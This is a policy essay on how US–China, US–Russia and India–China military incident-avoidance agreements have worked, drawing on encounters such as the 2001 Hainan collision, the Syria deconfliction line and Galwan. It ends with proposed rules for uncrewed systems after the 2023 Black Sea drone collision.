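In September 2015 the two sides added an annex on encounters between aircraft. Until then, no written rules covered one country's military aircraft intercepting another's over international waters, so pilots relied on custom, above all the duty to fly with "due regard" for the safety of others. Under the annex, an intercepting pilot should keep a safe distance, an intercepted pilot should avoid reckless manoeuvres, and neither should use uncivil language or unfriendly gestures. But much of the wording is conditional. Mark Valencia's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (The Diplomat, 2015) quotes a clause that applies rules only "to the extent practicable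 when compatible with mission requirements". A mission to drive a surveillance plane away may require flying too close.

| | Who takes part | Legal force | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 agreement | US and Chinese defence ministries | Binding, but mainly a duty to consult | Regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air | Detailed conduct rules |
| CUES, 2014 | 21 Pacific navies | Voluntary | Signals, radio phrases, acts to avoid | Rules for coast guards and fishing boats |
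| Memorandum, 2014 | US and Chinese defence ministries | Not binding | Conduct rules for naval ships | Rules for coast guards and fishing boats |
| Air annex, 2015 | US and Chinese defence ministries | Not binding | Conduct rules for military aircraft | A common standard for safe distance |

Kraska and Pedrozo, who taught at the US Naval War College, think the annex did harm. It says the parties "should" follow the Chicago Convention, which already legally binds them. It encourages pilots to talk to each other, then adds that they need not. It lets each country judge safe distance by its own rules. Glaser (2015), however, welcomed the annex in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters*, and The National Interest's *MOUs* argued that the 2014 memorandum created no new rules but reinforced existing ones.

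Vagueness is probably a greater weakness than the lack of legal force. A navy can complain about a breach of a voluntary rule too, if the rule is as specific as INCSEA's bans on particular acts. A duty to keep whatever distance is safe under a navy's own regulations is not that specific.

### Three encounters

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3's crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. China accused the American pilot of turning into the fighter, although the EP-3 was much larger and slower.

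Only the 1998 agreement existed at the time. The two militaries used it to discuss the collision, meeting in Guam that September and in Beijing in December, according to Pedrozo, but it set no standard for deciding who was at fault. The air annex would not have settled that either, because the United States could still have accused China of breaking it by failing to keep a safe distance, and China could have accused the United States of breaking it with a reckless turn. The collision was almost certainly an accident, but the close approach was deliberate. A week earlier, a Chinese frigate had ordered an American survey ship, the Bowditch, to leave waters off China's coast.

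On 8 March 2009, 75 miles south of Hainan, five Chinese vessels surrounded the Impeccable, an unarmed American ship towing a long underwater listening device. Two were cargo ships. Their crews tried to snag the cable, and the ships then stopped directly in front of the Impeccable, forcing it to make an emergency stop. The other three were a navy intelligence ship and patrol vessels from the fisheries and oceanographic agencies. Two months later, Chinese fishing boats came within 90 feet of a sister ship, the Victorious, whose crew drove them off with a water hose.

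The COLREGs already prohibited this kind of seamanship, no matter who was steering. The 2014 memorandum would have added little, because it covers navies and the Chinese navy ship took no direct part. Better signals would not have helped either, because the cargo ships' crews understood what the Impeccable was doing.

All three instruments were in force by 30 September 2018, when the Chinese destroyer Lanzhou came within about 45 yards (41 metres) of the bow of the American destroyer Decatur. That distance was less than a third of the Decatur's length, and the Decatur turned to avoid a collision. It was sailing close to Gaven Reef in the South China Sea to challenge China's claims there, and the Chinese crew had warned it by radio to leave. The negotiators had drafted the memorandum for encounters like this one, between naval ships whose crews were in contact, but it did not prevent the near-collision.

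### When risk is the purpose

Redden and Saunders offered an explanation in 2012 that fits all three cases. They argued that Chinese crews broke the rules selectively, near their own coast, to make American surveillance more dangerous and so persuade Washington to stop it. They also argued that the existing rules at sea and established custom in the air were good enough to prevent collisions, and that Chinese crews usually observed them. Chinese fighters routinely intercepted American planes without incident, and the two navies behaved professionally towards each other in the Gulf of Aden, where both were protecting merchant ships from pirates.

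The Gulf of Aden comparison is strong evidence for this view, because the same navy operated there under the same COLREGs but with a different purpose. The comparison is imperfect, though, since China sent so few ships that it could handpick their captains and crews, who may have been better seamen than those at home.

The economist Thomas Schelling called this tactic a "threat that leaves something to chance". One side makes an accident more likely and leaves the other to decide whether to continue. The tactic works best against an opponent who fears the accident more, which is how Redden and Saunders believed China saw the United States. They quote a Chinese officer who told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, but "we care about national security more".

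A safety rule does not solve this problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each surveillance flight is worth 1 unit to the United States, and a collision would mean a loss of 50 for the United States and 20 for China. If an ordinary interception carries a 1% risk of collision, the United States has an expected loss of 0.5 per flight, which is less than the flight is worth, so it keeps flying. If Chinese pilots fly closer and raise the risk to 3%, the expected loss rises to 1.5 and the flights are no longer worthwhile. China's expected loss is only 0.6 per flight, and it ends when the flights stop.

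If a rule lowered the risk to 1% again, the flights would resume, so China would prefer to keep the danger unless it got something in return. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating.

If the surveillance aircraft is a drone and the United States counts its loss as 5 instead of 50, a 3% risk means an expected loss of only 0.15. China would have to raise the risk above 20% to make the flight not worthwhile. Uncrewed patrols would therefore be harder to deter, but China might also treat them much more roughly.

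The United States kept flying, so the tactic has not achieved its main aim. China had other reasons to persist. Confronting the Americans pleased nationalists at home and helped the Chinese navy compete for money. Chinese leaders also thought an incident was unlikely to grow into a war. Redden and Saunders inferred these motives from official statements and patterns of behaviour, and warned that different parts of the Chinese government may not have agreed about the risk.

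The two sides made no known change to the text of the rules after 2015, so later events provide a rough test. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 "coercive and risky" interceptions of American aircraft since autumn 2021, more than in the whole previous decade. The average therefore rose at least fivefold, from below about 18 a year to at least 90. The Pentagon decided what to count as risky, and it had an interest in publicising Chinese misconduct. More American flights could also explain part of the increase, but the number of flights would have had to rise fivefold to explain all of it.

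American officials said that risky interceptions became less common after President Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in November 2023. Their description is weaker evidence than a count, but if it is correct, Chinese conduct worsened and then improved under the same rules, which suggests that political decisions mattered more than the wording of the rules. VERA Files' *U.S., China agree to avoid unintended war* quotes Bonnie Glaser, the China specialist who had welcomed the air annex, as saying that unsafe interceptions continued but fell in the year to September 2015. The 2014 memorandum may have contributed to that earlier decline, but the annex could not have, because the two sides signed it only at the end of that period.

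### China's case

China denies that it is breaking the rules. The dispute concerns its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), the sea up to 200 nautical miles from a country's coast where that country controls fishing and other resources. The United States and most other governments hold that foreign forces may operate there freely. China argues that military surveillance in its EEZ is a hostile act that harms the coastal state's security and violates the clauses of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that reserve the sea for peaceful purposes.

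Most lawyers reject this reading, but the convention's text leaves some room for it. Pedrozo, who thinks China's claim is baseless, quotes Tommy Koh, the president of the conference that produced the convention. Koh said the text did not clearly state whether a country may conduct military activities in another's EEZ, but that the negotiators generally understood it to permit them, which supports the American view. Brazil has declared a position similar to China's. The United States has never ratified the convention, so in the preamble to the 2014 memorandum it could say only that it observes the customary law the convention reflects.

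The strategic argument is stronger than the legal one. Foreign powers repeatedly intervened in China in the 19th and early 20th centuries, and much of its modern economy lies along the coast. American crews were collecting what Chinese officers called "battlefield intelligence", which could include information on submarines and air defences that the United States would use in a war. In 2012 China could not do the same off the American coast, so a rule that made surveillance safer for everyone would have mainly benefited the United States.

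However, China has not been consistent, because its own ships had surveyed the seabed in Japan's EEZ. Redden and Saunders hoped that such activity would bring China's interests closer to Washington's, as the Soviet Union's had come, and thought this might take 10 to 15 years. That period is nearly over. China now has the world's largest navy by number of ships, but judging by the Pentagon's 2023 count, a bigger fleet has not by itself made it more restrained.

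### Would an incidents agreement help?

Several American officers and scholars have called for a US–Chinese version of INCSEA. Admiral Timothy Keating supported the idea in 2007, shortly before he took command of US forces in the Pacific. Eric McVadon, the source of the widely quoted figures for the Soviet case, supported it after the Impeccable incident. They reasoned that specific rules and regular talks had reduced dangerous encounters with the Soviet Union and could do the same with China.

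Pedrozo, who advised the Pentagon during the negotiation of the 1998 agreement, considers this a "recipe for disaster". His most practical objection is that INCSEA binds only armed forces. Between 2005 and 2009, most Chinese interference came from the fisheries and oceanographic agencies, and in 2009 civilian crews took over the most dangerous part of it.

The rules could be extended to coast guard ships and fishing boats. Covering coast guard ships has become easier in one respect, because China has merged most of its maritime agencies into a coast guard and in 2018 put it under military command. In 2015 the US and Chinese presidents promised to develop rules for their coast guards, but there were still none in 2021. Fishing boats would be harder to cover, since a government can deny that it directs them.

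Pedrozo also feared that an agreement would help the Chinese navy win a larger budget and treat it as the US Navy's equal. When he wrote, the United States had 11 aircraft carriers and China had none in service. China now has three, so this objection is much weaker. Prestige can also help an agreement last, as it did with the Soviet navy. But if the Chinese navy gains prestige at home by confronting the Americans, it may have less need of the prestige an agreement would bring.

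His third objection is legal. Washington and Moscow both wanted free navigation, whereas Washington and Beijing disagree about what it includes. Pedrozo expected China to use any negotiation to demand that American forces keep a fixed distance from its territory, and then to push for an end to surveillance. The 2014 talks partly weaken this objection. According to Lincoln Daily News, the Pentagon said that China had raised American spy flights and that American officials had replied that the flights would continue. The two sides still reached an agreement, but it did not settle the dispute over surveillance. For that reason, Valencia predicted in The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) that it would probably not prevent some future incidents.

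Pedrozo and the Chinese government both objected that copying a Cold War agreement would define the United States and China as adversaries. By 2014, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by U.S. Pacific Command, both countries had accepted that they could not reconcile their views of the law and that they had to keep an unintended encounter from derailing the relationship.

Better rules could therefore help with unintentionally dangerous encounters, which are probably the majority. To reduce the deliberate ones, the United States would have to change what China gains from them. Redden and Saunders suggested offering fewer surveillance flights in return for Chinese concessions, or linking American tolerance of Chinese intelligence gathering elsewhere to Chinese tolerance of American operations near China. They also considered having American crews harass Chinese ships in response,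 but noted that the crews would then be breaking the standards of seamanship they were trying to uphold.

### Talks since 2022

The 1998 agreement has also been easier to suspend than INCSEA. In August 2022 China cancelled a meeting under it, along with other military talks, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings did not resume until April 2024, whereas the 1985 INCSEA review was only six months late. The difference reflects a Chinese view, described by Redden and Saunders a decade earlier, that good political relations must come before progress on military disputes. As a result, the meetings are most likely to stop when tension is high and an accident would be most dangerous.

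The 1998 forum is open at present. The two militaries met in Hawaii in May 2026 and again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026), they reviewed how each side had applied the 2014 rules over the past year and settled the agenda for 2027. The forum thus now reviews how the memorandum is applied, as the annual review does for INCSEA. The Chinese navy's statement did not give the number of incidents, so outsiders cannot tell whether conduct has improved.

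After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). An Associated Press report on ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), attributed the pledge to a one-page Chinese statement that was "light on details".

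The two militaries had apparently not signed the memorandum by 20 November. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Tserkovny's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Profil, cites a mid-November South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks and that negotiators hoped to reach agreement before a summit in Shenzhen. Presidents Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. The next day, Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) described the summit and the autumn's military contacts in detail but did not mention a signing, which a Chinese state newspaper would have had good reason to report.

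A crisis memorandum, like a hotline, could make a collision less likely to lead to war, though it would not make a close pass safer. China could accept one and still pressure American patrols, so a memorandum may be easier to agree on than a minimum distance. But if Chinese commanders become more confident that a collision will not escalate, they will have less reason to avoid one.

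## Safety arrangements between forces already in conflict: Syria and the India–China border

The two navies that signed the 1972 agreement were at peace. In Syria, by contrast, American and Russian forces backed opposing sides in a war, and Indian and Chinese soldiers have killed each other along a border their governments have never agreed on. The rivals still accepted limits in both places. Some limits made clashes rarer, for example by keeping forces apart, and others made them less deadly. A rule can do one without the other, since a ban on firearms may save lives in a brawl without preventing it.

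### The flight-safety memorandum

Russia began bombing in Syria at the end of September 2015, a year after an American-led coalition began attacking the Islamic State there. A Russian general walked into the US defence attaché's office in Baghdad and demanded that American flights over Syria stop, as Weiss and Ng recount in *Collision Avoidance* (2019), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. The flights continued, and on 20 October the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on air safety.

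Russia insisted on keeping the memorandum's text secret, according to The Washington Times (2015), but the Pentagon described the main terms. Crews had to maintain "professional airmanship" and use agreed radio frequencies, and the two sides set up a phone line on the ground and a working group (Ferdinando, *US, Russia sign memorandum on air safety in Syria*, 2015). Unlike INCSEA, the memorandum covered uncrewed aircraft (Inside Defense, *US, Russia sign Syrian airspace agreement*). It required aircraft to keep a "safe distance", but when reporters asked how far that was, the Pentagon's spokesman said only that anything "threatening or hostile" could be a violation.

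American law prohibited military cooperation with Russia, so US officers told the Russians only enough to keep them clear of US forces. The two sides did not agree to share targets or fight together.

The phone line, known as the deconfliction line, connected the coalition's air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar with the Russian air base at Khmeimim in Syria day and night. In May 2016 an American general said that the two sides tested it daily and that a colonel at his headquarters spoke to his Russian counterpart every other day (Sputnik, 2016). Calls became more frequent as the forces each side supported closed in on the same territory. American officials told Reuters in the summer of 2017 that there were 10 to 12 calls a day (Reuters, via VOA). By October there were 15 to 20, according to The Washington Times (2017).

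Ground forces got their own line that summer, after a Russian commander phoned at night to give American troops 48 hours to leave their base at al-Tanf or face attack. The coalition's commander, Stephen Townsend, asked the Russian whether he wanted to talk or fight, and he chose to talk. A young airman on night duty in Qatar had interpreted the call. Townsend wanted interpreters in the room with him so he could mute the phone and consult them. Robert Hamilton, the first head of the new team, describes the episode in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022). He thought ground forces were harder to keep apart than aircraft, because radar showed both sides most of what was flying but nobody knew where all the militias were.

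Proto Thema's *How one phone line keeps US, Russia from fighting in Syria* (2017) describes a typical call. A senior officer on one side called to tell the other about an operation, and a team of four Russian-speaking Americans put the call on speakerphone and interpreted.

The commanders also divided the country along the Euphrates. Russian and Syrian government forces were to stay west of the river, and the Americans and their local partners, the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), east of it, with a few exceptions. In November 2017 the commanders extended this boundary to the Iraqi border and agreed to give notice before crossing. According to Hamilton, neither the American nor the Russian government had approved the text he helped to negotiate, but both sides generally respected it.

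According to the coalition, Russian and Syrian aircraft crossed the river boundary six to eight times a day in late 2017, or on about 10% of all flights. If those figures are right, the boundary prevented many encounters but left several a day that could go wrong. In one encounter, a Russian attack jet nearly collided with an American F-22. A coalition spokesman said pilots found it hard to tell whether the Russians were baiting them or making honest mistakes.

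### What a phone call could and could not stop

In September 2016 coalition aircraft bombed Syrian government troops near Deir ez-Zor, mistaking them for the Islamic State, and killed dozens. The Americans stopped the attack after Russian officers objected over the phone line. A call was the right remedy because the coalition had made a mistake and wanted to stop as soon as it knew the facts. Even so, the US military's investigation found that the Russian caller waited 27 minutes for his usual contact instead of passing on the message, and that the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes in that time.

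Calls rarely stopped a deliberate attack. In June 2016 Russian aircraft dropped cluster munitions on the al-Tanf garrison. American officers phoned at once, but Russian aircraft struck again 90 minutes later, and their pilots ignored the agreed emergency frequencies. In 2017 Russian officers would call to say they planned to strike the Islamic State at a given location, and the Americans would reply that the SDF were there. The Russians carried out most of these strikes anyway, hitting just in front of the SDF to slow their advance.

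The line could even give Russian commanders a reason to take risks. Weiss and Ng found that the Russians often created danger to force the Americans to hold a call, meet in person or redraw a boundary. In September 2017, Russian and Syrian government troops crossed the Euphrates the night before the first meeting on boundaries, and the resulting agreement let them keep a small area on the eastern bank.

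The arrangement's most public test came on 18 June 2017. According to CENTCOM's *Coalition Defends Partner Forces from Syrian Fighter Jet Attack* (2017), forces allied with the Syrian government attacked an SDF-held town at about 4:30 p.m. Coalition aircraft flew over in a show of force, and coalition officers phoned the Russians to try to stop the firing. At 6:43 p.m. a Syrian Su-22 dropped bombs near the SDF, and an American fighter immediately shot it down.

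The next day the Russian defence ministry said that the coalition had not used the line between the two air commands. It ended its participation in the memorandum and announced that its air defences would track any coalition aircraft or drones west of the Euphrates as targets (TASS, *Russia cuts deconfliction channel with Washington after US downs Syrian jet*, 2017). Both accounts may be accurate, since the coalition's call concerned the attack on the ground and CENTCOM does not claim that anyone warned Russia before the fighter fired.

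Australia paused its air strikes in Syria after the Russian threat, according to NPR's *Australia halts airstrikes in Syria after Russian military threat* (2017). But General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the hotline had remained in use over the previous few hours (Prothom Alo, *Russia warns US after Syrian warplane downed*). Russia announced several suspensions of the hotline, but as of March 2019 it had never closed. China did stop its maritime safety meetings with the United States in 2022. The most likely reason for the difference is that Russian pilots shared the sky with American pilots every day, so closing the hotline would have put them at risk immediately.

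The deadliest test came on 7 February 2018, when about 500 fighters, among them Russians from the private military company Wagner, attacked an outpost near Khasham where American special forces were working with the SDF. The Russian contingent came from the small area east of the river that Russia had kept. American officers repeatedly warned the Russian headquarters before and during the fight, and Russian officers denied any connection with the attackers. American forces then killed or wounded hundreds of the attackers.

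The calls did not prevent the battle, but Russia did not retaliate, possibly because its officers had already disowned the attackers and Moscow could deny that the dead were its own. Hamilton gives more weight to deterrence, arguing that the Russian military tests an opponent's limits but stops when the opponent is clearly willing to enforce them. Both explanations could be true. In either case, a deconfliction line only works for forces that a government admits to controlling, and drones are easier to disown than a force of 500 men.

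### From patrol collisions to the fall of the Syrian government

In late 2019 American troops left parts of north-east Syria and Russian troops moved in. The river no longer separated the two forces, and they patrolled the same roads, though the phone line still existed. John Dunford's *Northeast Syria Patrol Routes Map*, published by the Institute for the Study of War, describes them routinely obstructing each other. In one confrontation, American and Russian vehicles collided and several Americans were injured.

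In July 2023 American commanders accused Russian fighter pilots of harassing MQ-9 drones over Syria by dropping flares on parachutes in their path. One flare badly damaged a drone's propeller. Russian officers accused the coalition's drones of breaking the flight-safety rules. The memorandum covered uncrewed aircraft, so these incidents fell within its scope. Nobody died, and the United States kept flying its drones and did not retaliate. The lack of a crew probably made it easier for Russian pilots to harass the drones and for the United States not to retaliate, although Russian pilots also flew dangerously close to a crewed American surveillance plane that month.

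After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, Russia no longer had an ally to support from the air, so most of the air traffic the memorandum was meant to manage disappeared. Neither the United States nor Russia seems to have announced a formal end to the memorandum, and its present status is unclear.

### Four agreements about an unmarked line

India and China fought a war over their border in 1962. Their forces now face each other across the Line of Actual Control (LAC), which is 3,488 km long by India's count. In many places the two armies disagree about where it runs, so each sends patrols into ground that the other considers its own. Four agreements, among others, set out how their troops should behave:

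- 1993. Each side respects the LAC, keeps its forces nearby to a minimum and pulls back if the other side cautions it that it has crossed. The text, reproduced as the Stimson Center's *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace and Tranquility* (1993), left troop ceilings and verification to later talks.
- 1996. Neither side opens fire, sets off explosions or hunts with guns within two kilometres of the LAC. The two sides also promised to limit tanks, heavy guns, missiles and other major weapons in the border area, again to ceilings they had still to negotiate.
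- 2005. If patrols meet face to face, both stop, advance no further and return to their bases at the same time, without using or threatening force. Each side gives 15 days' notice of exercises near the LAC with more than about 5,000 troops and avoids exercises with more than about 15,000, according to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.
- 2013. Neither side follows the other's patrols where they disagree about the LAC. In a face-off, both show "maximum self-restraint" and prevent any exchange of fire (India's Ministry of External Affairs, *Agreement on Border Defence Cooperation*).

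The 1993 rule on pulling back works only if both sides agree on who has crossed the LAC; otherwise, each patrol thinks the other should leave. The 2005 procedure is better designed because both patrols withdraw and neither has to admit a mistake, but it cannot settle who may return the next day. The Delhi Policy Group's *Stabilising the Line of Actual Control* notes that the 1996 agreement called for an exchange of maps showing where each side thought the LAC ran. The two governments completed that exchange only for the middle sector, which is the least disputed.

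The ban on firing depends much less on the map. Soldiers in a disputed strip are usually within two kilometres of both versions of the LAC. Everyone present can hear a shot, whereas checking troop ceilings would have needed inspectors.

Complaints moved slowly. In 2014 India's defence minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that Chinese troops had tailed an Indian patrol on 2 June. India protested six weeks later, at a meeting of border officers on 15 July. Opinion on the 2013 agreement had been divided from the start. During about a year of negotiations, a three-week face-off at Depsang led to speculation that China had used pressure to get the agreement (*Border Defence Cooperation Agreement*, 2014).

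The procedures worked better for an accident involving an uncrewed aircraft. In December 2017 an Indian drone crossed the LAC and crashed on the Chinese side. India said its operators had lost contact with the drone because of a technical fault, and that border troops had immediately asked their Chinese counterparts to help find it. The 2013 agreement provides for this kind of help with stray "aerial vehicles". China protested but the matter went no further, even though a long stand-off at Doklam had ended a few months before.

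### The Galwan clash and the ban on firing

In the spring of 2020 large Indian and Chinese forces confronted each other at several places in Ladakh, in the western sector. On 6 June their commanders agreed to separate them. On 15 June, according to Indian accounts, a party went to check whether Chinese troops had removed a post in the Galwan Valley, and a fight broke out that lasted for hours. The soldiers used stones, clubs and iron rods. Twenty Indian soldiers died. China later acknowledged four deaths, though several reports suggested that it had lost more (MK, *ITBP Chief Confirms Ongoing China Face-Offs In Arunachal*, 2026). These were the first deaths in fighting on the border since 1975.

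CNAS describes two post-Galwan views of the agreements. One is that they may have prevented more deaths by leading troops to fight with fists and clubs. The other, held by some Indians, is that China's recent actions have made the agreements nearly meaningless and that both sides now regularly violate them.

The evidence for the first reading is stronger than it might seem. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, said a few days after the clash that the Indian soldiers had been carrying firearms, but that by long-standing practice troops did not use them in face-offs. If he was right, armed soldiers held their fire while their comrades were being killed. A fight in September 1967, before any of the four agreements, suggests what could have happened without that restraint. A scuffle over a wire fence at Nathu La in Sikkim turned into days of machine-gun and artillery fire that killed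 dozens of soldiers.

However, the written rule may not fully explain the restraint. Nobody died in fighting on the border between 1975 and 1996 either, so the restraint is older than the 1996 agreement, which may have recorded an existing habit. Both countries also had nuclear weapons by 2020 and good reasons to avoid a war. The agreement probably made the rule clearer, so a soldier could expect the other side not to shoot and had less reason to shoot first.

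That same expectation could make brawls more common, since pushing and punching look safe when nobody will fire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the ban the armies would clash twice a year and each clash would have a 10% chance of growing into a battle, for an average of 0.2 battles a year. If the ban cut that chance to 1% but emboldened the troops to clash ten times a year, the average would be 0.1. The ban would halve the risk of a battle, but with five times as many clashes, more soldiers would be injured or, as at Galwan, killed. The ban would increase the risk of a battle only if the armies clashed more than 20 times a year.

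By June 2020, the agreements had failed to limit the number of clashes. The troop restraints had not stopped either army from massing, and the face-off procedure had not made the patrols go home. The ban on firing, which limited the severity of clashes, held at Galwan but then weakened. Indian media reported that the Indian army had given commanders more freedom to use firearms. Each army accused the other of firing warning shots near Pangong Lake on 7 September 2020, the first gunfire on the border in decades. Nobody was hit. When hundreds of soldiers fought at Yangtse in Arunachal Pradesh in December 2022, they again used clubs and nobody died, so the ban seems to have survived the 2020 gunfire.

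### Patrols since 2020

From 2021 the Indian and Chinese armies pulled back from several places where they had confronted each other in Ladakh and left buffer zones that neither patrolled. On 21 October 2024 India announced a patrolling agreement, reported the next day in Vision IAS's *India and China reach agreement on patrolling arrangements* (2024). It allowed patrols to resume at Depsang and Demchok, the last two friction points of 2020. Like the Euphrates boundary, buffer zones and patrol schedules reduce the number of encounters but do not make a clash less severe if one happens. The governments have not published the 2024 terms, so outsiders cannot check whether either side is keeping them.

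Confrontations in the eastern sector had been escalating since July 2026, despite any calm elsewhere along the border. In October the head of the Indo-Tibetan Border Police, which guards the LAC, confirmed an "ongoing" face-off with Chinese troops at several places in Arunachal Pradesh. This was his force's first public acknowledgement of the confrontations. India's foreign ministry said that trouble arises when Chinese forces "diverge from established patrolling patterns" (IANS, *India, China held talks in eastern sector recently*, 2026). China replied that its patrols were normal and that it strictly observed the agreements. The state's chief minister was less accusing, saying that the two sides' patrols sometimes cross because China does not accept the line that India uses (Sultan, *Arunachal CM calls India-China border face-offs ‘transgression, not intrusion’*, 2026).

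The governments have responded mainly by talking more. On 25 August they agreed to add two meeting places for generals and two border hotlines (Li, *China-India border situation ‘remains generally stable’*, 2026). In November senior commanders held nearly ten days of talks aimed at easing tensions before winter (Outlook India, *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border*, 2026). This was their second round in the sector since September (Hindustan Times, *India-China military commanders’ talks focus on border management, outstanding issues along LAC*, 2026).

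The Indian border police have put a drone platoon in every border battalion and earmarked 70% of a 4-billion-rupee grant for drone warfare. The ban on firing spared lives at Galwan partly because soldiers could fight in other ways, such as with clubs. A drone built to fire or explode has no such alternative, so a rule for drones would have to keep them unarmed near the LAC or keep them away from it.

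## The 2023 Black Sea drone collision and proposed rules for uncrewed systems

On 14 March 2023, in international airspace over the Black Sea, a Russian fighter collided with an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted surveillance drone, which then crashed into the water. Six years earlier, Chinese sailors had seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. Most of the conduct rules that might have applied in these cases assumed somebody was aboard. Two CNAS studies, from 2021 and 2024, propose rules for uncrewed systems. These rules could make accidents between such systems less likely but would probably not have stopped the harassment that led to the Black Sea collision.

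### Two incidents with nobody aboard

The US military said that two Su-27 fighters intercepted the MQ-9, dumped fuel on it several times and flew in front of it before one of them hit the drone's propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia's defence ministry denied any contact and said that the drone had been flying with its transponder off, had entered airspace that Russia had restricted for its war in Ukraine, and had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre. Two days later the Pentagon released video from the drone. It shows a fighter releasing fuel as it approaches. The picture cuts out during another pass, and when the picture returns, a propeller blade is bent.

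The video strongly supports the American account of the collision, but American officials thought the pilot probably hadn't meant to hit the drone. If so, the harassment was deliberate and the collision was an accident, as was almost certainly true off Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministers spoke by phone the day after the drone collision, and the United States did not retaliate. Restraint may have been easier because no American had died.

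On 15 December 2016, Chinese forces seized an underwater vehicle that the American survey ship Bowditch was operating 50 nautical miles from the Philippine coast, as the lawyers Schmitt and Goddard recount. A Chinese frigate had ordered the same ship away from China's coast in 2001. The vehicle was a glider, a slow, unarmed craft that collects data such as water temperature and salinity. The United States demanded it back, calling it a "sovereign immune vessel", which would mean that no other state could lawfully board or seize it. China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up to protect passing ships. China returned the glider five days after taking it.

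China's explanation that the glider was an unidentified device was weak, because the Bowditch was close by and its crew had radioed to ask for the glider back. China could make that claim only because the glider had no crew aboard.

### Which rules applied

Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine commander who also wrote CNAS's 2024 study, writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that the Russian pilots' conduct would have violated INCSEA if the MQ-9 had been crewed. INCSEA covers only manned aircraft, so its specific rules did not apply. The general duty to fly with due regard for others did apply, but it is too vague to settle a dispute about a particular pass.

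A similar gap applied to the glider. According to Shugart, the 2014 US–China memorandum provides that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without explicit consent. The seizure closely fits that description, but the memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed vessels. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the 2024 study, traces the problem to the definition of "military vessel", which the negotiators borrowed from CUES and Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under Article 29, a warship has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, and the glider had neither.

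At sea, the COLREGs apply to "vessels", and lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed craft is one. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) found no consensus among scholars and other interested parties, and Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, published by the US Naval Postgraduate School, also describes the question as disputed. Even if an uncrewed boat is a vessel, some of the duties assume there are people to perform them. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* gives the example of keeping lookouts on duty around the clock.

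| Rules | Do they cover craft with nobody aboard? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| INCSEA, 1972 | Not aircraft | No specific ban on harassing a drone |
| CUES, 2014 | Uncrewed aircraft in part, but not uncrewed ships | No means of communicating with uncrewed craft |
| US–China memorandum, 2014 | Apparently not ships | No ban on blinding sensors or jamming control links |
| US–China air annex, 2015 | Unclear | Little guidance for two uncrewed aircraft that meet |
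| US–Russian memorandum on Syria, 2015 | Yes, aircraft | Applied only over Syria |
| COLREGs | Only if the craft counts as a vessel | Lookouts, lights, sound signals and the duties of an absent master |

The 2014 US–China memorandum shows why adding "uncrewed" to a definition would not be enough. It discourages commanders from shining lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, because a dazzled crew may lose control of the ship. An uncrewed boat could also go out of control if a laser blinded its cameras or a jammer cut its control link, but the memorandum contains no guidance on either.

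### Would a rule have prevented the collision?

CNAS's 2024 study concludes that confidence-building measures probably would not have, because they cannot stop a state that sees an advantage in breaking them.

In 1983, Soviet ships stopped harassing the search for the wreckage of KAL 007 after the United States complained under INCSEA. If the agreement had covered drones, American officers could have sent MQ-9 video to the Russian naval attaché after an earlier, less serious intercept. The Russian command might then have restrained its pilots before the collision.

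Events in Syria suggest the opposite. The 2015 flight-safety memorandum covered uncrewed aircraft, yet in July 2023, four months after the Black Sea collision, a Russian pilot badly damaged another MQ-9 there with a flare. This is the closest thing to a test of whether covering drones in an agreement protects them, and it supports CNAS's position. The test is imperfect because the memorandum's "safe distance" requirement was much vaguer than INCSEA's bans on particular acts. But Russia had, if anything, a stronger motive to interfere with American drones over the Black Sea, since it was at war with Ukraine and the United States was giving Ukraine intelligence.

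If INCSEA had covered drones, it might therefore have changed the later dispute more than the encounter itself. Russia's defence ministry could defend its pilots by denying that they had touched the drone. Under a rule against dangerous passes at drones, it would also have had to explain why they dumped fuel on it.

### The 2021 proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement

CNAS published a proposal by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for an "international autonomous incidents agreement" two years before the collision. They modelled it on INCSEA and on maritime prize law, which governed the capture of ships in wartime. Prize law began in the 12th century and developed mainly between the 15th and the 19th. Warships and privateers (private ships licensed to attack an enemy's trade) were often out of reach of their governments, much as an autonomous boat is when it loses its radio link. The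 rules therefore settled beforehand which ships they could attack, how they had to identify themselves and how they should treat captured crews and cargo.

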